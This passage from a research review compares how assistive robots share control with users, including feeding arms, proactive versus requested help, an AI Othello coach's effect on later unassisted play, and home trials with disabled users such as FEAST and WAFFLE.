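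So the first group compared two methods that both helped with the awkward part, while the second compared one that helped with it and one that mostly left it to them. As one person said of blending, "most of the hard work was done by me". Javdani and colleagues favour this explanation, which fits their measurements well.

Practice is a less likely cause. One participant in the first experiment disliked the policy method at first but came to prefer it slightly, and might have liked it more with further use. But participants in that experiment had each used the method at least six times, counting practice, and those in the second only five. The groups' backgrounds may matter more, since people who work with robots might enjoy steering one or be better at it.

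The joystick recordings suggest that a mismatch between the robot's strategy and the person's own was another cause. Some people who preferred the policy method changed how they steered, letting the arm do most of the moving and pushing only to correct it. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the arm. This helps explain the disagreement within the first group. It might also explain the difference between the tasks, because everyone has to point the fork downwards, which leaves little to disagree about. But the recordings can't show whether people disliked the policy method because the arm moved differently from how they would have moved it, or pushed against the arm because they already disliked the method.

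The two experiments differed in too many ways to separate these causes. A direct test could give the same people the same plate of food, with the fork already pointing downwards in half the attempts. If the timing of help is what matters, the preference for the policy method should shrink in those attempts.

### Wrapping presents beside a robot

In a third experiment, 28 people tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot across the table stamped the same boxes. The robot had its own part of the job, so the task is closer to teamwork than to assistance as defined here. The robot still had to predict what the person would do next, because the two couldn't easily work on the same box at once.

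One version of the robot stamped the boxes in a fixed order. Another predicted the person's next box, chose a different one and kept to that choice. The third used the policy method and could change direction at any time. The researchers counted a collision whenever the robot's hand came within 8 centimetres of the person's, and the third version had none. People spent 0.5 seconds waiting for it, compared with 1.6 for the fixed-order version. But the whole job took 65.9 seconds with the third version, compared with 60.6 with the second and 58.6 with the first.

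People gave lower ratings after a collision, but the robot's method made no clear difference. On a seven-point scale, the average ratings were about 5.3 for the policy method, 5.2 for the robot that kept to its choice and 5.1 for the fixed robot. Javdani and colleagues think a faster version of their method might have done better. The version they tested saved people about a second of waiting but added five to seven seconds to the job.

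### Who should start the help

In these experiments, the robot either helped throughout or waited until it could predict the goal. *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution* (Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues, 2016) examined who should decide when help begins. Eighteen people each worked with a two-armed robot to arrange objects on a tray. The robot knew the correct arrangement and had to move at least one object that was outside the person's area.

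With *requested* help, the robot acted only when the person said, "Robot, can you help me?" With *delayed* help, it acted when progress was slower than expected. The paper calls this "reactive", although the person gives no command. With *proactive* help, it moved an object whenever it could do so without getting in the person's way.

| | Requested | Delayed | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects the robot moved, out of four | About 2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
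| Objects the robot moved, out of six | About 3 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| People who ranked it first | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| People who ranked it last | 3 | 14 | 1 |

In a separate question, 12 of the 18 said they would rather let the robot take the initiative. The robot handled about half of the objects whether they controlled the timing or it acted proactively, so they didn't simply want less work. But when they controlled the timing, they spent longer waiting after a request and finished later than with proactive help. Some described the robot that waited for trouble as "lazy" or "hesitant".

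The experiment may have favoured a busy robot. Participants had to record each step on a tablet afterwards, so they had something else to do while the robot moved. The experiment also had no condition without a robot, so the results can't show whether any of the three kinds of help was better than working alone.

Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026) added that baseline in *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*. Their 18 participants built a seven-layer tower of toy bricks from memory after seeing the colours for 30 seconds. One brick for each layer was on the far side of the table. People built a tower alone, with a small wheeled robot that helped on request, and with a robot that fetched the distant brick unasked.

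Both kinds of help made people slower than working alone, probably because they waited for the robot. Yet 12 of the 18 participants preferred proactive help, five preferred to ask for help, and only one preferred to work alone. They found the task less physically demanding with the robot, rating it 1.6 out of 7 with proactive help and 3.2 without help. Whether the robot helped therefore depends on whether the person cares more about saving time or about not having to get up for bricks.

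The result supports the 2016 finding, but less clearly than one would think from the numbers alone. The proactive robot also told people when they had made a mistake. The other robot did not, so some people may have preferred the proactive one for that reason. An operator sitting nearby, who appeared only to monitor the robots, controlled both of them, which removed most of the errors a real proactive robot would make. Arreghini and colleagues contrast their result with a 2017 article by Baraglia's group, which they say found that most people wanted to control the timing, although most people in the 2016 experiment did not.

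Proactive help is useful partly because people may hesitate to ask. *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025) studied an assembly task in which some participants wasted time trying to recover from problems alone. Two never finished, and two others finished with a piece missing. Eleven participants thought a proactive robot would be helpful, but six warned that very prompt help could be annoying or inefficient. One said an expert would want the robot to wait longer.

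In *When May I Help You?*, Vitry, Maeder and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result. They put 28 pairs of people in an escape room with a child-sized talking robot. For half the pairs, the robot answered only when somebody said its name. For the others, it responded to everything they said and asked how they were doing after 90 seconds of silence. Pairs had about 98 exchanges with the proactive robot and 29 with the one that waited for its name.

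Ratings of the two robots didn't differ significantly. Thirteen of the 14 pairs with the quieter robot solved the room, compared with ten of the 14 with the proactive one. The paper reports a p-value of 0.077, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if the robots were equally good. But that calculation treats the 56 participants as independent, although partners succeed or fail together. Counting pairs instead gives a p-value of about 0.33, which is very weak evidence of a difference.

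The effects also depended on the person. People who had used language models before solved the early puzzles faster with the robot that waited for its name. They may have been better at asking it useful questions, though the experiment didn't test this.

The tray robot and the operator of the brick robot knew the finished arrangement, so their unprompted help was usually right. The escape-room robot could look up facts about objects, but nobody had told it which ones mattered or how to solve the puzzles. It also helped by talking, which is harder to ignore than a brick at the edge of the table, especially for two people trying to talk to each other. These differences may explain why participants liked the robot's initiative in the first two experiments but not in the third. None of the three experiments tested what happens when a robot acts early on a wrong guess about the person's goal.

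### Moving before the request

Huang and Mutlu's experiment with the smoothie arm did test this. Twenty-four people ordered five fruits from an arm that moved early and five from one that waited for each request. The table shows the average time from the request until the arm grasped the fruit:

| | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Waited for the request | 8.8 |
| Moved early, all requests | 6.3 |
| Moved early, correct prediction | 5.4 |
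| Moved early, incorrect prediction | 7.4 |

Even when the prediction was wrong, the arm was faster on average than one that had waited. When the predicted fruit wasn't next to the right one, the average was 8.1 seconds. A wrong guess therefore wasted little time in this layout, though it would waste more if the fruits were further apart.

People rated the early-moving arm as more aware of what they wanted. In interviews, eight said they preferred it and two preferred the arm that waited. One of the two found it "freaky" that the early-moving arm seemed to guess from her gaze, and the other had seen it set off in the wrong direction. The timing data don't capture these reactions, but designers should also consider whether an arm unsettles its user.

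The experiment also doesn't show whether the arm's movement influenced the orders. Huang and Mutlu counted a prediction as correct if the person then asked for the predicted fruit. If some people asked for a mango because the arm was already heading towards it, the arm would seem better at predicting than it was. The weak trends in *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making* make this a reasonable concern. In a better test, people would write down their choice before the arm moves.

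### What people can do when the help stops

All these experiments measured people's performance while they had help. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) also measured performance afterwards, without help. Participants solved a board-game puzzle with an AI chat assistant and then solved similar puzzles alone. The researchers gave the assistant the best next move every time, so it nearly always had the right answer. The assistant acted as a coach but would give the move to anyone who asked.

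In the main study, 111 people played the end of a game of Othello with the assistant, and 100 others played without it. People with the assistant finished with an average of 27.3 discs on the board, out of 64, and those without it finished with 21.5. On the two later puzzles, which everyone played alone, the group that had used the assistant was ahead by only 0.25 discs, which is well within the range of chance. On average, the help had little effect, good or bad, on how well people played by themselves afterward.

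People's scores varied with how they had talked to the assistant. The researchers sorted each message by type. Some people thought aloud, explaining why they were considering a move, while others just asked what to play. The table shows how closely each habit was linked to people's scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link:

| | Score with the assistant | Later score alone |
|---|---|---|
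| Thinking aloud more often | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Asking for the move more often | +0.38 | −0.22 |

Asking for the move was associated with a better score during the assisted game and a worse one later. One participant sent only "[W]here?!" and then "now?" four times, in a conversation that lasted 68 seconds. This person won the assisted game with 33 discs and then averaged 24 when playing alone. An earlier study of 139 people playing Connect Four also found that those who did well alone had thought aloud more often.

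The design doesn't support the claim that thinking aloud caused people to do better later. Participants chose how to talk to the assistant, so those who explained their reasoning may already have been paying more attention to the board. Li and colleagues checked whether earlier skill could explain the link, using each person's first move, their confidence in it and their own rating of their ability. These measures didn't explain the link, but they were poor predictors of how well people played even without the assistant. The researchers describe the link as an association and propose an experiment that would assign some people to think aloud.

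They have causal evidence for a narrower claim, that people's wording changes the help they get. They took real messages, changed the wording and sent them to the assistant again with the same board and conversation. The assistant was more likely to give a direct answer when the new wording asked for the next move, and it described the board more when asked about the previous move. It is still unknown whether that help changes what people learn.

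Other evidence suggests that some kinds of help can do harm. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, in which unrestricted use of a language model improved high-school students' mathematics results during practice but worsened them afterwards. A version designed for teaching avoided much of this harm. In the Othello study, no group did reliably worse alone than people who had never had the assistant. Participants who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages did better by 1.8 discs per game.

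People may not notice how much they have learned. After playing the puzzles alone, participants who had used the assistant rated their own success higher than the others did, although the two groups' scores were nearly the same. One participant lost the assisted game badly, with 19 discs, but then averaged 36 alone, which tied for the best result in the study. This person had asked the assistant about general principles and never for a move, yet called it unhelpful because it hadn't simply given the best move and a strategy.

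## Use in homes and accounts from disabled users

Most participants in those experiments could have done the task with their own hands, and few used the robot for more than one session. Interviews and home trials include the people assistive robots are meant for, but they are small and usually have no comparison group. *Kiri-Spoon* (Keely, Franco and colleagues, 2025) tested a soft spoon that closes around food. Sixteen people without disabilities compared ways of controlling the robot that held the spoon, and four disabled adults and a caregiver tried the spoon at a residential centre.

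A study of a few users can reveal a problem that nobody in a laboratory thought of and how someone got around it, but not how many other people would have the problem.

### How much of the meal to automate

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm fed pieces of fruit to ten people with mobility impairments in a laboratory. Participants always chose the fruit. In the low-autonomy version, they also chose how the fork went into it, the angle at which the robot offered it, and when the robot moved towards their mouth. Three other versions each automated one of these choices. Participants tried each of these three versions twice, once without errors and once with a deliberate error.

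The ratings didn't differ significantly between versions, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that more autonomy isn't always better, but ten people are too few to rule out a real preference. Each partly automated version still asked participants to make the other two choices, and they didn't find that these versions took less effort. One participant wanted to give a single command and "have it fly down there and give me food", but also wanted to control the speed.

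The six participants with more severe limitations rated the robot as more useful than the other four did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people who can move more expect more of a robot. The difference may also reflect what each person could do without the robot. One participant, who had access to a robot arm with no automation, said that using it to eat one piece of fruit would take about 45 minutes. The robot in the study took about a minute and a half. Another participant said that using the study's robot, for all its limitations, "totally beats going hungry".

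On average, participants said they would accept the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time and failing to deliver it to the mouth about 25% of the time. These answers are partly guesses, because the robot in the study always recovered after one failed attempt. No participant noticed the deliberate timing mistake, a five-second delay after they opened their mouths.

People preferred speaking commands to the robot when they ate alone, but with their caregivers they preferred using a web page, perhaps because every spoken command began with "Alexa, ask the robot to". Even so, one participant liked being able to tell the robot what he wanted and go back to the conversation, and another found the web page too distracting. *Design Principles for Robot-Assisted Feeding in Social Contexts* (Nanavati, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) found that disabled people who watched videos of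 a feeding robot also valued discreet commands, such as pressing a button.

### Whole meals outside the laboratory

In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues took a robot arm to an office, a conference room and a cafeteria. Five participants and Jonathan Ko, a co-author who is paralysed from a spinal cord injury, each used the arm to eat a meal of their choice, controlling it through a web page on a phone or tablet.

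The typical bite took between 1 minute and 2 minutes 26 seconds, depending on the person, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Users who operated the page by voice or with a mouth joystick were slower, partly because they couldn't give commands while chewing. The robot picked up food on 65% to 88% of attempts.

Across the six meals, the diners solved 47 problems themselves through the web page. Researchers stepped in 24 times, for instance to move the plate or restart a program. Most users still rated the robot above their caregivers for control and independence.

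Usability grades for the robot ranged from A+ to F. The F came from a man who had less to gain from it than the other users because he can sometimes feed himself, using a technique that already does much of what the robot does. He thought the robot would help people who can't do this.

Ko then used the robot at home for five days and fed himself ten meals, some in bed and some in his wheelchair. According to the University of Washington's *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025), he might be watching television in low light or working in bed. The lighting interfered with the software that located his face, and his laptop and mouth joystick left the arm little room to move. The robot delivered at least 80% of bites to his mouth by itself in only six of the ten meals, and Ko did more of the steering in the other four.

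He still valued the result. He sometimes dislikes how other people feed him, and said of the robot, "It'll take me 3 times as long, but I'm not going to be frustrated".

Ko was able to eat with the robot while watching television, during dinner with a caregiver, and while a caregiver did the laundry. He couldn't work over breakfast or a snack, because he had to pay attention to the robot and he types by dictation, which he can't do with his mouth full. He thought he could have worked while eating if the plate had stayed there all day and no researchers had been waiting for him to finish.

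Ko's caregivers had to prepare suitable food and help set up the robot. He said that if this took too long, they would reasonably prefer to feed him themselves. One caregiver said they had to choose foods that he likes and that the robot can also pick up. He likes ramen, for example, but expected the robot to have trouble with it. Ko chose each bite, but the robot's limits had already ruled out some meals he might have wanted.

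### What people asked to change

In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) showed videos of a feeding robot to 21 people who need help to eat, and asked what they would want from it. They made 46 kinds of request, some of which conflicted. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as possible, while another had a breathing tube in the neck and had to eat slowly. One wanted the robot to choose the bites during social meals. Another said that pressing a switch and then waiting for something to happen would feel like losing control.

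One set of defaults can't suit all these people, and a person's needs may change as an illness progresses. FEAST therefore has a language model translate each user's requests into new settings. A separate check rejects any setting outside approved limits, and the robot then tells the user what has changed. For safety, the model can add only three kinds of step to the robot's routine: pausing, waiting for a gesture and moving back. By the researchers' own count, FEAST can handle 36 of the 46 kinds of request, compared with 17 and 15 for two earlier systems.

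Two co-authors then tested the robot at home. Aimee Whitneck has multiple sclerosis and leans forward to take a bite. Benjamin Howe has a spinal cord injury and very limited neck movement, so the robot puts the food inside his mouth. After a practice meal, each ate three meals with the robot: one alone, one in front of the television and one with other people.

Some of their changes were matters of personal preference. Whitneck asked the robot to feed her as fast as it could and to dip her strawberries deeper into the cream. Howe told it to stop talking. Other changes depended on where their companions sat. Whitneck had the arm move back after every bite so that it wouldn't be in the way of her companion, who sat across from the robot. Howe's companion sat directly in front of him, and he sometimes forgot the robot was there.

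Both Ko's robot and FEAST also gave users ways to work around failures:

| What went wrong | What the user did |
|---|---|
| Reflections on Ko's forehead confused the face detector | Had a caregiver put a cap on his head |
| Ko didn't trust the robot to find his face in poor light | Set a starting position from which one button brought the fork to his mouth |
| The robot could not find an acceptable path to Ko's food | Steered the arm to a new position and let it try again |
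| The robot mistook Whitneck's lean towards the straw for the nod that ends a drink | Switched from the nod to a button |
| FEAST went back for more food with an uneaten bite still on the fork | Told it to skewer an empty part of the plate, then tried the bite again |

The last workaround makes sense only to someone who understands how the robot works. Whitneck and Howe could also ask the robot to explain its actions. When Whitneck asked to use a button after taking a sip, the language model also applied the change to the fork and the face wiper. She found the mistake by asking how each action ended, then wrote a more precise request.

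Other problems were harder to fix. Whitneck wanted more ranch dressing on her potato wedges than on her chicken, but the robot had only one setting for dipping, so she had to keep changing it. Howe couldn't see the screen while the robot held a wiper to his mouth, and he forgot what the robot was waiting for him to do. He suggested a small display on the gripper.

The robot picked up food on 106 of 122 attempts, or 87%. Both teams treat 80% as good enough, citing Bhattacharjee and colleagues, but the average answer in that study implies about 70%. Over FEAST's six meals, researchers stepped in 18 times and answered 20 questions, so the robot was not yet ready for anyone to use alone.

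Whitneck and Howe both said that FEAST gave them more control and independence than their caregivers did. Most laboratory studies lack this comparison with the help users normally get. But both had worked on the project for more than two years, and Ko had also helped to develop the robot he tested, so their ratings may be generous. Their workarounds are stronger evidence than their ratings, because they would have had no reason to invent a fault and then fix it.

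*Preserving Sense of Agency*, a separate study of household robots, may help explain why changing the settings matters. Participants rated how much they felt in charge of robots with different levels of autonomy. They largely kept this feeling with a robot they had programmed themselves, even though it acted on its own. For riskier jobs, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, they more strongly preferred robots that gave them direct control.

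### When the goal is dinner with friends

One participant in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* often just has a drink when she goes to a restaurant with friends, and takes her food home. She can already get the food, but she misses out on eating it with the others. Bites per minute would be the wrong measure of how well a robot helps her, since she might want a slow meal with a good conversation.

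The study had six disabled participants and did not use a working robot. Participants described restaurant scenes aloud, an image generator drew the scenes, and the researchers asked what the robot should be doing at each moment. The results show what people hope for, but some of them might change their minds after using a real robot arm for an evening.

Participants wanted the robot to track how the meal was going without constant commands, for example by getting ready to help with payment as the meal ended or planning a clear route to the door. But they did not want it to start shared activities. One person imagined telling the robot to lift her glass for a toast. If the robot lifted it without being told, it would be making a social gesture on her behalf that she might not want to make.

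They also wanted the robot to communicate quietly, with a beep or a light instead of speech. One suggested red, yellow and green lights to show what the robot was about to do. This could warn the user without interrupting anyone, whereas a robot that gave no signal might startle everyone at the table.

Participants disagreed about how much the robot should blend in. One wanted it black instead of white, and another wanted it small enough not to distract. But one imagined it in a bow tie, and another wanted it to introduce itself and settle an argument about who would pay. An unobtrusive robot is probably a sensible default, but it wouldn't suit everyone.

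Several participants pictured a caregiver working with the robot. One pointed out that an aide who knew her well could correct the robot when it misunderstood her. Participants were less comfortable with a robot that tried to work out their diagnosis. They preferred it to respond to what they told it or to visible signs, such as a shaking hand.

Whitneck's dinner with friends shows how a setting that works when someone eats alone can fail in company. FEAST normally waits ten seconds before starting the next bite. She had extended the wait to 100 seconds, but that still wasn't long enough. The robot's movements were no more demanding than before, but the deadline divided her attention: "I kept watching the countdown while trying to keep up with the conversation," she said.

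### Reading readiness without a command

A robot can watch for signs that the person is ready instead of using a countdown. The usual sign is an open mouth, but people also open their mouths to talk. Howe solved this by creating his own gesture, holding his mouth open for longer than he would in speech. Whitneck didn't need a special gesture because FEAST's standard detector responded only when she opened her mouth very wide.

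*WAFFLE* times bites without a deliberate signal from the user. Its software uses one second of data from sensors on the user's head and neck to predict how many seconds remain until she wants the next bite. The robot moves forward if the prediction is below a threshold and stops if it is above. The user sets the threshold on a scale from cautious to assertive. If the prediction is five seconds, a robot with a six-second threshold moves forward, while one with a four-second threshold stays where it is.

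Because the software keeps updating its prediction, the fork doesn't have to travel all the way to her mouth after a wrong guess. The system in *Human-Robot Commensality* decided once and then completed the movement. It also needed cameras and microphones on the table and had to observe two companions, which would make it hard to use at an ordinary dinner.

WAFFLE's software learned from 14 people without impairments, who sat in a wheelchair with straps to limit their movement. Six held down a button to bring the fork closer. For the other eight, a researcher secretly controlled the fork, watching for chewing, talking and glances at the robot, so the software learned partly from the researcher's judgment of when people wanted a bite.

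Two people with motor impairments later tried it at home with the FEAST robot, and it worked well for both. It could be especially useful to someone who controls a robot with her voice or mouth, since she can't give commands while chewing. But some people's chewing or head movements may differ from those of the 14 people in the training data, and a trial with two users is too small to show how often this would cause mistakes.

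### Speed and control for different users

Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, tested shared control with 24 wheelchair users at a trade fair in Düsseldorf. Twenty had limited arm and hand function, and three had none. Participants used a robot arm to take a box from a shelf and put it in a basket. The software suggested a direction of movement, shown as an arrow in smart glasses. Participants could follow the suggestion or look for another, using head movements, a joystick or buttons.

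All the participants completed the task, though most found the system tiring at first. When they rated how much automation they wanted from 0 to 10, more participants chose 5 than any other number, and nobody chose the highest levels. They wanted to stay independent of technical devices, but many thought some automation was essential. These answers may partly reflect the system they had just used, because Goldau and colleagues didn't give them a fully automatic arm for comparison.

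Many participants couldn't tell what the arm would do if they followed an arrow, and wanted it to show which object it was aiming for. Some wanted to be able to ignore the suggestions and steer manually. People who already used a robot arm with an ordinary joystick found it hard to adapt, because the software kept changing which way the controls moved the arm.

These answers don't necessarily conflict with the view of the participant in the fruit study who wanted the robot to do everything after one command, because "autonomy" can mean different things. In Javdani and colleagues' experiment with able-bodied volunteers, the fully autonomous arm chose the bite, whereas in the fruit study the person chose it and the robot did the rest. Someone could reasonably dislike having the robot choose but still want it to do everything after they have chosen.

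Steering also takes much more effort for some people than for others. An able-bodied volunteer can easily steer an arm to a bite of food with a joystick, but for a person who would need 45 minutes to do the same, letting the arm move automatically may be the only practical way to choose what she eats. The disabled users in these studies mostly asked for control over the food, the timing, the speed and the signals. Ko wanted to steer the arm mainly when its automatic movements failed.

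Speed also mattered to these users. Whitneck asked for the fastest setting, and a participant in the fruit study said he wouldn't want some of the slower ones in his daily life. Ko accepted a slow meal because the alternative was being fed in a way he disliked. The able-bodied volunteers compared ways of operating a robot, so their preferences can't show how much time someone in Ko's position would give up to feed himself.

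Some of Javdani and colleagues' volunteers had to struggle against an arm aiming at the wrong spot, whereas Ko could pause his robot and steer the rest of the way himself. He said he would have been frustrated if the robot had kept repeating a failed movement, but with this one, "it is within my control".
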